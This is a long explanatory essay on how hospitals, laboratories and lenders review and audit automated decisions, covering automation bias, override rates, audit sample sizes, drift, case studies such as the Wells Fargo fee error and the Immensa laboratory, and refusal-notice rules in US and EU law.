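A radiologist who reads only the referred mammograms sees cancer about two and a half times as often as before, which should make each cancer harder to miss. But the radiologist also knows that the software flagged every image as suspicious, and so may recall more healthy women. The images are also harder to read on average, with no easy ones in between. Over the years, the radiologist may forget how much normal breasts vary.

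These effects oppose each other, so radiologists could find either more or fewer of the cancers in the mammograms they still read.

Suppose the hospital instead asks a radiologist to glance over the 60,000 cleared mammograms as a precaution. Only 12 of them, or one in 5,000, contain a cancer, and the software has already called them all normal. The radiologist is more likely to agree with the software because cancers are so rare and because of automation bias, so a quick look is unlikely to find many of the 12.

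Laboratories can have a similar problem with the reports their software holds back. If only about one in 15 needs attention, as in Siriraj Hospital's validation study, a technologist may start releasing them without much thought.

### Whether a human check makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises his work as finding that institutions have repeatedly used such rules to legitimise systems without fixing their underlying problems. For example, a regulator might worry that a program misses some cancers, but allow it because a radiologist will check every result. If the radiologist usually agrees with the program, the check will catch few of the missed cancers, but it will still have helped get the program approved and given the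 developer less reason to fix it.

Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment supports part of this argument, because the professionals did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. European law nevertheless relies on human oversight to reduce such risks.

The reply is that a badly designed review should be redesigned. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should respond to that study by reorganising the work instead of giving up AI. They also distinguish automation bias, which is a lapse at the moment of decision, from a gradual shift of attention to other tasks. That shift may do no harm if the hospital preserves the skills it still needs.

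Human review sometimes works. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The researchers estimated that investigation rates differed less by race, ethnicity, gender and social position than they would have if staff had followed the score alone. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when their instructions encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.

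These results contradict the claim that human review never helps, but they don't show that a particular hospital's or lender's review works. Redesigning the review also can't help a reviewer who lacks the necessary information. A technologist who sees the same five normal results as the software will not discover that a nurse swapped two tubes. Green's objection is strongest for faults of this kind. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that European law should require tests of human oversight, which would at least reveal reviews that catch no errors.

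### Arranging the review

One way to limit automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's, much as in one arrangement of the UK's EDITH trial. The evidence that this works is indirect. Dratsch and colleagues showed that a wrong suggestion can mislead radiologists, but they did not show that judging first prevents this. A radiologist who judged first could still abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong suggestion.

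People seem reluctant to change an answer they have already given. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This reluctance protects them from bad advice but also makes them ignore good advice. Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's output also takes time, and they must make that first judgment without the kind of software marks that helped radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial.

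A hospital or lender can measure whether reviewers catch errors by mixing files with known faults into their ordinary work and counting how many they find. The test needs a fair number of these files, because a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 83%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that reviewers' training include cases the software is known to have got wrong, though as a principle of good design and not as a result from a trial.

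Too many planted cases would spoil the measurement. Adding 60 cancers to the 60,000 cleared mammograms would make cancer six times as common, and radiologists might then search harder than usual. The planted cases should also resemble the software's real mistakes, and someone has to remove them before a letter goes to a patient or a lender pays out a loan.

Reviewers need enough time to look at more than the recommendation. In Chen and colleagues' study, loan officers added less profit at the busiest hours and on working days around national holidays, times the researchers use as signs of mental fatigue. When officers showed signs of fatigue or of distrust in the software, their contribution fell by up to about 1.4% of the money lent, more than the gain of up to about 0.5% from the information they collected. The study doesn't establish how many minutes a file needs, but a manager can check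 whether reviewers agree with the software more often as the queue grows.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, says it is a mistake to assume that operators have the authority to decide or a working way to override the system. Formal authority may not be enough. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system should not hurt a reviewer's career, as it can when managers judge staff by the number of files they finish.

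Paying reviewers for good outcomes has mixed effects. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began counting the default rate of approved loans in its officers' evaluations. Officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and conflicts of interest harmed their decisions less, but fatigue and distrust of the software harmed them more. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had participants act as loan officers with AI predictions of default. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they avoided reading the explanations.

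Guidance may also help. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

To preserve skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how staff perform with and without it. Keeping the records separate is sensible because good results with the software can hide a decline without it. Practice alone may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the software arrived, and detection still fell in those examinations.

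### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers change. Managers can track it easily, but a rate near zero can mean either that nobody is really checking or that the software is nearly always right. Among the 60,000 cleared mammograms, a perfect radiologist would override only 12, or 0.02%, while one who never looked would override none.

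If the hospital or lender also knows how often the software is wrong, a low override rate sets a limit on how much the reviewers can be catching:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ software's error rate

Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 are wrong. If underwriters override 20 recommendations, they have caught at most 10% of the errors. If the lender didn't know how many recommendations were wrong, it couldn't tell from the number of overrides what share of the errors its underwriters had caught.

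A higher rate is not necessarily better. The table shows three invented underwriters who each review those 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong.

| Underwriter | Override rate | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides with good judgement | 2% | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Overrides with poor judgement | 2% | 50 | 150 | 300 |

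The last two have the same override rate, but one halves the number of errors and the other increases it by half. Something similar happens in courts. According to *Man and machine*, judges in one trial followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, and another study found that only some judges did better than the algorithm.

If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the software's result, the lender can also see how often they disagreed with the software and then deferred to it. The override rate alone doesn't distinguish deference from agreement.

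A lender should also count the overrides that approve applicants separately from those that refuse them. *Unequal Uncertainty* considers software that warns the lender when its prediction about an applicant is uncertain. After a warning, an underwriter might approve someone the software wrongly scored as risky, or refuse someone it scored as safe. If most of the refused applicants belong to a minority group, the review leaves those applicants worse off than the software alone would have, even if the total number of overrides looks reasonable.

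## Finding errors after decisions have been released

An override rate covers only the cases a reviewer sees. When software finishes a case alone, the lender or hospital learns of a mistake only if something later happens to the borrower or patient and someone traces it back to the decision. In many cases, no later event would show that the decision was wrong.

### Outcomes that nobody learns

Hospitals as well as lenders face the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines whose outcome anyone learns. A hospital that sends women with flagged mammograms for more tests learns which flags were right. When the software wrongly clears a woman, the hospital finds out only if she is later diagnosed with cancer.

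In the VALAB evaluation, experts assessed all 591 blood-count reports, but in daily use a laboratory would review only the 257 that VALAB held back. It would learn that 58 of them needed human review and 199 did not. It would not know about the 24 faulty reports among the 334 that VALAB released, so it couldn't calculate the program's sensitivity.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A lender with a million loans still has no repayment record for a type of applicant it always refuses, so retraining the software on those loans won't correct mistaken refusals.

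When people made the decisions, their disagreements provided some of the missing evidence. A lenient underwriter approved some applicants whom a stricter colleague would have refused, and their repayments showed whether the stricter colleague was right. A single program applies the same cutoff to everyone, so the lender loses that evidence. It can recover some of it by lending to a small random share of the applicants just below the cutoff, though this will cause some extra defaults. A hospital can do something similar without endangering anyone, by having a radiologist read a random share of the images that the software has cleared.

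### One fault in every matching file

Suppose 20 underwriters together handle 1,000 files a day, and each makes a mistake in one file out of 100. The 10 mistakes a day affect different kinds of borrower, and some are in the borrower's favour. Someone who reapplies will probably get a different underwriter and a correct decision.

A wrong formula affects every file that meets its conditions, usually in the same direction. A borrower who reapplies will be affected again, and applying to another lender may not help if it uses the same program. Software that mishandles two files in 1,000 makes fewer mistakes than the underwriters, but those mistakes may all affect the same kind of borrower. A manager who tracks only the overall error rate would see only the improvement.

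Because the software repeats the same error, a lender that finds the fault can correct the formula once and search its records for everyone affected, which it could never do for a tired underwriter's mistakes. The search works only if the lender has kept the data behind each decision and recorded which software version made it.

### How many files to audit

An audit sample is a set of released cases, picked at random, that a person checks to estimate the error rate. If a share p of all released cases are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n is:

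(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 files has only a 4.9% chance of containing no errors. A lender that finds none in 300 files can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, so a lender needs 3,000 files without an error to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. One error in 300 files raises the limit to about 1.6%.

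Serious errors may be much rarer than that. The seven specialists in the study by Miler and colleagues objected to about one in 4,400 of the results that the rules would have released. An audit would need to check about 13,000 results to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. Miler and colleagues also assessed the risk from the 45 disputed releases with a standard method that scores each possible failure, and every score was zero. However, the study would probably have missed any swapped tubes.

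The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error they look at. If they recognise only half, a clean sample of 300 shows that the true rate is below about 2%, not 1%.

An audit can also limit how long a new fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a lender's software decides 1,000 files a day and a fault affects two of them. The lender audits a random 5% of files each day, and its auditors recognise half of the affected files they draw. Each affected file then has a 2.5% chance of revealing the fault (5% × 50%), so the average number of people affected by the time an auditor finds one is:

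1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = 40

At two a day, that takes about 20 days.

| Share of files audited | Share of affected files recognised | Average days to find the fault | Average number of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One in ten | 100 | 200 |
| 5% | Half | 20 | 40 |
| 5% | All | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | Half | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | Half | 5 | 10 |

Giving auditors what they need to recognise every affected file, such as the original payslips, would help as much as doubling the number of files they check.

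Luck makes a large difference too. If reviewers recognise half of the affected files they see in the 5% audit, the lender has an even chance of finding the fault within two weeks. But about one time in 20, the fault will last around two months and affect nearly 120 people. The first affected file may also look like an isolated slip. If the lender corrects it and investigates only after finding a third similar file, the average rises to 120 people and 60 days.

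A lender that relied on a single audit of 300 files would probably miss this fault. In about three out of four such audits, the auditors would not recognise any affected file. The lender could then truthfully report an error rate below 2% while two people a day were getting the wrong decision.

A repeated fault is easier to find if the lender samples every type of file. Suppose the two files affected each day are among 20 with an unusual fee. If auditors take 10 of their 50 files from that group, they will find the fault in two days on average, after it has affected four people. The lender only needs to know that these files are a separate type, not that the fee calculation is wrong.

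### Checks that lenders and laboratories already make

US lenders check samples of their loans before and after closing. Under rules that Fannie Mae introduced in September 2023, a lender's reviews before closing had to cover a number of loans equal to at least 10% of the previous month's closings, capped at 750 a month. After closing, the lender had to check a random 10% of its loans or a statistically valid sample, and finish within 90 days. Fannie Mae revises these requirements periodically, and its guide lists the current figures.

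A lender that closes 400 loans a month would check about 40 of them after closing. If it finds no errors in those 40, it can conclude only that the error rate is below about 7%. A year of clean samples would lower that limit to about 0.6%. If the check comes 90 days after closing, a fault that affects two people a day will affect another 180 before the lender sees the first affected file.

Samples of closed loans also leave out everyone the lender refused. The FHA has long required lenders to review some rejected applications too, which is how a lender would find good borrowers the software had turned away.

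American laboratories have a similar rule for cervical slides. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory testing, a laboratory must re-examine at least 10% of the cases a technologist has read as negative, before reporting them. The sample must include some women at higher risk. If the sample were random, even a perfect second reader would catch only about a tenth of the missed abnormalities, so the rule is more useful for identifying a careless technologist than for protecting each patient.

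CLIA also requires a laboratory that finds cancer or a serious precancerous change on a woman's slide to re-examine any of her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has. This check starts from a known bad outcome, so the laboratory reviews few slides but is far more likely to find a mistake in them. Hospitals that let software clear images could likewise re-examine a patient's cleared images whenever cancer is diagnosed later. The 10% rule applies to slides that a technologist has read, so it does not by itself require anyone to check a slide that a machine has filed without human review.

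Chemistry laboratories run control samples every day that they test patients. CLIA also requires proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends samples without telling the laboratory their correct values. For most tests, a laboratory gets five samples three times a year and passes a round if it gets at least four right. A laboratory that got one result in ten wrong would still pass about 92% of its rounds. Proficiency testing can therefore expose a badly set analyser, but not an occasional fault.

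Neither kind of sample tests the autoverification rules thoroughly. A proficiency sample, for example, has no earlier result for the same patient, so it can't show whether the delta check works. The laboratory has to test its rules separately with made-up patients, and again whenever it changes the software.

### Watching for drift

Software that was accurate in testing can become less accurate when the patients, equipment or data change, a problem known as drift. Laboratories watch for one form of it by tracking the average of their patients' results. If the average sodium result rises one morning, the analyser is a more likely cause than a sudden change in hundreds of patients.

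A hospital can similarly track how many images its software clears. The number might change sharply after the hospital installs a new scanner or updates the software. But this check is poor at detecting missed cancers. In the earlier screening example, the software cleared 60,000 of 100,000 mammograms, including 12 of the 600 with cancer. If its sensitivity fell from 98% to 90%, it would clear another 48 women with cancer, raising the total to 60,048. Ordinary variation from year to year would hide the difference.

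Having a radiologist read a random 5% of the cleared mammograms would not quickly confirm a fall in sensitivity either. That sample of 3,000 would contain about three cancers after the fall, compared with fewer than one before, and the radiologist might not recognise them all.

The hospital could instead rerun the software on 500 old mammograms known to show cancer. At a sensitivity of 98% the software would miss about 10, and at 90% about 50, so the difference would be obvious the same day. This is a good test of a software update, but it can't reveal a problem with a new scanner, because the old images came from the old scanner.

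In the debate that Carey reported, Warren Gefter objected that hospitals have no reliable real-time warning of drift. The arithmetic supports him only on missed cancers, where evidence builds up slowly however good the monitoring software is. A hospital could notice a broken scanner or a faulty update within a day. Gefter's opponent, Saurabh Jha, said that radiologists' role would become quality control. If so, hospitals would have to pay radiologists to keep reading some images that the software had already reported as normal.

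### Wells Fargo's attorneys' fees

The best-documented faults come from ordinary formulas and settings rather than AI. Such faults led Wells Fargo, a Sheffield hospital and the Immensa laboratory in Wolverhampton to release large numbers of wrong decisions.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury paid mortgage companies to offer struggling homeowners loan modifications, meaning new terms with lower payments. Wells Fargo used software to decide who qualified. One input was the attorneys' fees from starting foreclosure, and the Treasury's programme limited how much of these fees the bank could count. According to the borrowers' account in *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), the software added the limit to the actual fees instead of treating it as a maximum. If the limit was $2,000 and the lawyers had charged $1,500,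 the software would have used $3,500. As a result, some homeowners who qualified appeared not to.

The bank's count of those affected kept rising.

| Date | Homeowners wrongly denied | Homes lost to foreclosure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | about 625 | about 400 |
| November 2018 | 870 | about 545 |
| Late 2020 | not stated | 1,246 |
| August 2021 | about 3,000 | not stated |
| December 2022 | 3,200 accounts | not stated |

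Techdirt's *Wells Fargo Admits 'Computer Glitch' May Have Contributed to 400 Foreclosures* (2018) quotes the bank's first disclosure, and Fortune (2018) reports the second. The figure for late 2020 combines 505 borrowers in a court settlement with 741 whom the bank identified shortly after a judge approved the settlement. The borrowers' lawyers give the estimate of 3,000 in *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2021). The last figure comes from a regulator's order, which the law firm WBK summarises in *CFPB Closes 2022 with $3.7 Billion Consent Order Against National Bank*. The main advantage of a repeated fault is that everyone who meets the faulty rule's conditions can be listed, but Wells Fargo took years to produce such a list.

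The fault lasted from 2010 to 2018. In its first disclosure, the bank said that an internal review had found the error and that it had corrected the error in October 2015. But the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, said in an order quoted in *Wells Fargo Hit With $3.7B Fine From CFPB* (2022) that the bank had known about the problem since 2013 and had determined in March 2018 that it was still not fixed. The CFPB concluded that the bank had known for years before it dealt with the problem. The borrowers' lawyers say the 2015 correction was partial and a related error continued until 2018.

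Borrowers could not have noticed the error, because a homeowner who gets a refusal sees neither the fee used in the calculation nor the decisions on other people's applications. Alicia Hernandez lost her New Jersey condominium in 2015 and learned of the miscalculation from a letter in 2018.

In 2016 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, found a different fault in one of Wells Fargo's decision programs. The program had miscalculated escrow, the money set aside for taxes and insurance, on 76,720 accounts and caused about 184 wrong refusals. The mistake with attorneys' fees still continued for another two years.

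The software added the limit to the actual fees, so the total exceeded the limit in every file with any fees. A simple rule that stopped any file with fees above the limit, like a laboratory's limit check on potassium, would have held all of these files on the first day. An employee could also have found the error by recalculating a few refusals by hand. Samples of newly closed loans would not have helped, because these were refusals to people who already had mortgages. *Plaintiffs' Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021) alleges that the bank failed to test and audit the software adequately. The case ended in a settlement, but the failed correction supports the allegation, because rerunning old refusals through the corrected program should have shown that some were still wrong.

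### Down's syndrome screening in Sheffield and Norwich

In early 2000, a computer at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, from about 1 in 1,500 at age 20 to 1 in 100 at age 40, and the software got the women's ages wrong because it mishandled dates after 1999. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reports that the hospital told 154 women, most of them over 35, that they were at low risk when they were at high risk.

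The error went undetected for four months. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy to have abortions.

This was another case of selective labels. Women with a high-risk result could have a further test that gave a definite answer, but women with a low-risk result usually had no reason to, so the hospital might not learn whether their results were correct until birth. A hospital that relied on outcomes to find errors would have had to wait months.

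High-risk results are common among women over 35, so a weekly count of these results by age group should have shown an unusual drop well before four months had passed. An even quicker check would have been to enter an invented 40-year-old patient on the first working day of January and compare the result with a hand calculation.

Outside monitoring later caught a similar error at the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital. The Great Yarmouth Mercury's *Norfolk Norwich University Hospital admits baby screening blunder* reports that staff entered wrong information in July 2009, which skewed the risk calculations. A national service that reviewed the quality of Down's screening every six months discovered the error about 15 months later, in October 2010, and the hospital had to recheck 2,247 tests. At least one earlier review should have fallen within that time, so regular reviews don't guarantee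 that a fault will be caught at the next one.

### The Immensa laboratory

Immensa, a private company, tested COVID-19 samples for the British government. Its Wolverhampton laboratory began work under a new contract on 2 September 2021. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, the immediate cause of the errors that followed was that laboratory staff had set the wrong thresholds for how much virus counted as a positive result.

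Between that date and 12 October, when the government suspended the laboratory, it ran 417,000 tests. UKHSA first estimated that about 52,000 should have been positive, but Immensa had reported only 9,000. A revised estimate put false negatives at about 39,000, or some 950 a day. Many people who received them would have gone to work or school believing they were not infectious. BBC News reported the possible death toll in *Immensa lab errors may have led to 23 Covid-19 deaths*, though nobody can trace each infection back to a wrong result.

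Members of the public and local officials were the first to notice the errors. People were testing positive on a rapid test at home and then negative on the laboratory test, which was supposed to be more accurate. A public health team recorded the first such cases in Bristol on 8 September, six days after testing under the new contract began, and many more reports followed. Unlike the people affected at Wells Fargo, these people had a second result to compare with the first.

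NHS Test and Trace, which ran the national testing programme, looked for the fault in the wrong place. Its public health advisers thought home tests were the most likely cause, and an internal review later blamed the delay largely on a "steadfast assumption" that laboratories could not be at fault. The team handling the reports was also logging about 8,000 issues and incidents a month. On 22 and 30 September, local staff named the Wolverhampton laboratory as a possible cause. They had noticed that the share of positive results from a test site in Weston-super-Mare had fallen when its samples started going to that laboratory. UKHSA's investigators found no evidence that anyone followed this up. On 7 October, analysts showed that the conflicting results came mainly from certain regions, and checking individual samples then led to the laboratory within days.

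The most useful number was the share of positive tests at each laboratory, which NHS Test and Trace had been emailing to its staff in a daily report all along. Immensa's share was below 1% on most days, but UKHSA's later estimate implies that it should have averaged about 12%. At around 10,000 tests a day, that meant fewer than 100 positives instead of more than 1,200. In late September the share jumped as high as 18.9% before falling again.

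The laboratory operations team said it did not actively monitor these figures because they depended on where the samples came from. People with symptoms, for example, test positive more often than care home staff having a routine check. Comparing the same test site before and after it changed laboratories avoids much of this difficulty, as the staff concerned with Weston-super-Mare had realised.

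Testing known positive samples would have been another quick check. Immensa had compared its results with another laboratory's in August and reported that it correctly identified every positive. UKHSA's investigators could not tell whether that comparison was too weak to reveal wrong thresholds or whether staff set the thresholds wrongly afterwards. Repeating the comparison in the first week of service, with some samples that contained little virus, would probably have exposed the fault in either case. NHS Test and Trace had expected a full verification report within 14 days of the launch, but the investigators found no record that it arrived. The first quarterly contract review was due in November, after the laboratory had closed.

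An earlier complaint had also gone unresolved. In February and March 2021, during Immensa's previous contract, Welsh officials questioned an unusually high share of positive results among care home staff without symptoms. NHS Test and Trace passed on Immensa's own explanation without adding any analysis. The Welsh officials sent a more detailed report in April, but neither side could later find a reply to it. Because the suspected error was false positives, investigating it might not have prevented the later false negatives, but it could have led someone to watch the laboratory's positive results more closely.

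UKHSA's investigators could not show that any single weakness in the government's oversight had allowed the error, but they concluded that staff could have found it sooner with information they already had. They recommended setting levels for each performance measure at which someone must investigate. In a separate account of changes made after the incident, the agency describes steps to detect similar laboratory errors earlier (UKHSA, 2022).

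## Giving reasons and letting people contest a decision

Members of the public noticed the Immensa errors before officials did because they had another result to compare with the laboratory's. A refused mortgage applicant can often make a similar comparison. The borrower whose $6,500 income went into the form as $5,600 knows the right figure and has a strong reason to check it, whereas an auditor would find the error only by happening to pick that file. But the borrower probably won't think to check the income unless the lender explains that it was the reason for the refusal.

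People are fairly good at finding mistakes in their own records. In a study reported in 2012 by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, 1,001 people went through their credit reports. One in four found a mistake that might affect their credit score, and one in five got a credit bureau to correct something. About one in 20 got a correction large enough that they might have been offered better loan terms. Researchers helped them read the reports, so people working alone would probably find fewer mistakes.

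Applicants rarely report mistakes in their favour. Someone who earns $5,600 and gets a loan because the form says $6,500 is unlikely to complain. Letting people contest decisions therefore helps a lender find mistaken refusals, but the lender still needs audits to find mistaken approvals.

### The American refusal notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its detailed rules, Regulation B, require a US lender to give a refused applicant a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice can include the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

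The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give specific reasons that describe factors they actually used. A lender can't leave out a main reason just because it looks odd. If a scoring system marked someone down for the age of their car, the lender must list that in the notice. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

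The reasons a lender must give also depend on whether software or an underwriter refused the application. If the applicant failed on the software's score, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed and an underwriter then refused, they must come from what the underwriter reviewed. If the score fell between a pass and a fail and an underwriter then refused, the notice must draw on both. Many applications that software refers to an underwriter will be of this last kind, so the lender needs to record what the software counted against the applicant, even though a person made the final decision.

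The notice is poorly suited to catching errors because the lender need not explain how a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In our example, it could write "debt-to-income ratio" without mentioning 46% or $5,600, so the borrower would know roughly where to look but would not see the wrong number. A lender that wants applicants to catch its mistakes should print the income, debts and savings it used. At Wells Fargo, a letter showing $3,500 in attorneys' fees might have alerted a homeowner whose lawyers' bill was $1,500.

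The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used in the refusal, with up to four factors that lowered the score (or five if one is the number of recent credit enquiries). The CFPB warns that a lender who lists these factors must still give the reasons for refusal. The factors and the reasons can differ a good deal in mortgage lending, because Desktop Underwriter assesses risk without using the credit score.

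Some people never get a notice. The lender doesn't owe one to an applicant who expressly withdraws, for example because they are tired of waiting for an underwriter, but an applicant who stops responding during the wait has not expressly withdrawn. A loan officer who informally tells someone that a past bankruptcy rules out a mortgage has refused an application, so that person is entitled to a notice.

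### One refusal with two main reasons

In an invented example, a lender uses a scorecard that adds up points for four factors and refuses anyone below 200. Our borrower scores 188. The CFPB commentary accepts two ways of picking the reasons for the refusal. The lender can compare the borrower's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants. The factor with the largest shortfall is the main reason.

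| Factor | Borrower's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 40 | 55 | 15 | 60 | 20 |
| Late payments | 55 | 60 | 5 | 85 | 30 |
| Savings after closing | 48 | 45 | −3 | 55 | 7 |
| Age of accounts | 45 | 42 | −3 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 188 | 202 | 14 | 245 | 57 |

The law allows a lender to explain the borrower's 188 points by comparing the borrower with either people who only just passed or all applicants. Under the first comparison, the borrower's main problem is the debt-to-income ratio. Under the second, it is late payments, because most applicants have cleaner records than those near the cutoff.

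But they would lead the borrower to do different things. With the correct income, the ratio would be 40%. If that earned 55 points, the total would be 203 and the borrower would pass. Someone told about the debt ratio might check the income and find the typing error, while someone told about late payments might spend a year paying every bill on time and never learn of the error. The comparison with people who just passed is not always better, since the other comparison could more clearly reveal a stranger's late payments on the borrower's credit report. A notice listing four reasons would include both factors here, but in a model with 30 inputs, the faulty one could be left out.

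Machine-learning models add another difficulty, because how much one factor raises the risk of default can depend on the other factors. Suppose an applicant with no problems has a 2% chance of default. Late payments add 4 percentage points. A high debt ratio and low savings add nothing separately but add 6 points together. An applicant with all three problems has a 12% chance of default.

One way to rank the causes is to remove each problem in turn and recalculate the risk. Removing the late payments lowers the risk by 4 points, while removing either the debt ratio or the low savings lowers it by 6. A popular alternative, the Shapley value, averages what each problem adds over every order in which the three could be introduced. The debt ratio adds 6 points in the half of the orders where it comes after low savings and nothing in the rest, so it averages 3. Low savings also average 3, for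 the same reason. Late payments always add 4, so they rank first by the Shapley value and last by the removal method.

Both calculations are valid. Removing one problem at a time shows which single change would help most, while the Shapley value divides the whole risk among the problems. The CFPB also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of its own two. Since those two can disagree, a lender has wide discretion and could even choose the method that produces the least embarrassing reasons. The lender should settle on a method before it refuses anyone, and an auditor can run a second method on a sample of refusals to see how often the main reason changes.

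### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex software. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), Circular 2022-03 barred lenders from using complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on a standard form. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague.

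CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but for now the bureau does not rely on them. Articles still cite the circulars as though they were in force, including the one that WTOP carried in 2026.

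The withdrawal has limited effect because the circulars were policy statements that created no legal duties of their own. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, and none of them excuses a lender whose model is too complicated to explain. State regulators and refused applicants can also enforce the law. The National Consumer Law Center, which trains consumer lawyers, argues that the withdrawn documents remain useful in court (NCLC (2025)).

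The CFPB also left the notices unchanged when it amended Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, in force since July 21. The most important one for automated lending removes the "effects test", under which a rule that looked neutral could still count as discrimination if it hurt one group more than others.

The bureau may have issued newer guidance, but the evidence is weak. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that repeats the 2022 position. Liput runs a risk-management company that serves lenders. The bureau's news page doesn't list the circular, but it also omits the April rule. The number looks like a mistake for 2022-03. A lender should find the original before citing it.

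### European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a person to intervene.

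The word "solely" left a gap when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. In Germany, a company called SCHUFA calculates credit scores, and lenders use them to decide whether to lend. After a lender refused a woman, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It explained its method only in general terms and treated the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision, but the lender had never seen the calculation and so could hardly explain it.

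In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection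 authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

This kind of explanation would help our borrower: "With a monthly income of $6,500 instead of $5,600, you would have scored 203 and passed." It shows the incorrect income, which the American notice need not do. But a European applicant has to request the explanation, while an American lender must at least send a letter offering reasons. The EU's 2014 directive on mortgage credit requires lenders to tell refused applicants when a decision used automated processing, but not to volunteer the reasons.

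The EU's AI Act, which is still being phased in, adds a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision and how an AI system contributed to it. The right applies to certain listed uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy, and the decision does not have to be solely automated. An applicant refused by an underwriter who had consulted an AI system could therefore ask for an explanation. The right does not cover most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates as part of medical devices.

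Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make significant automated decisions without needing a contract, a specific law or consent, as long as they do not use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a person to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The change is small for a refused mortgage applicant, because lenders could often rely on the contract exception before. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, so the position of companies that only supply scores is less certain in Britain.

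### What a human review can change

The right to human intervention entitles an applicant to a review by the lender's own staff, not by an independent body. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant supplies. US credit law gives applicants no general right to such a review, although HUD's rules require an underwriter to review FHA applications that the scorecard does not accept.

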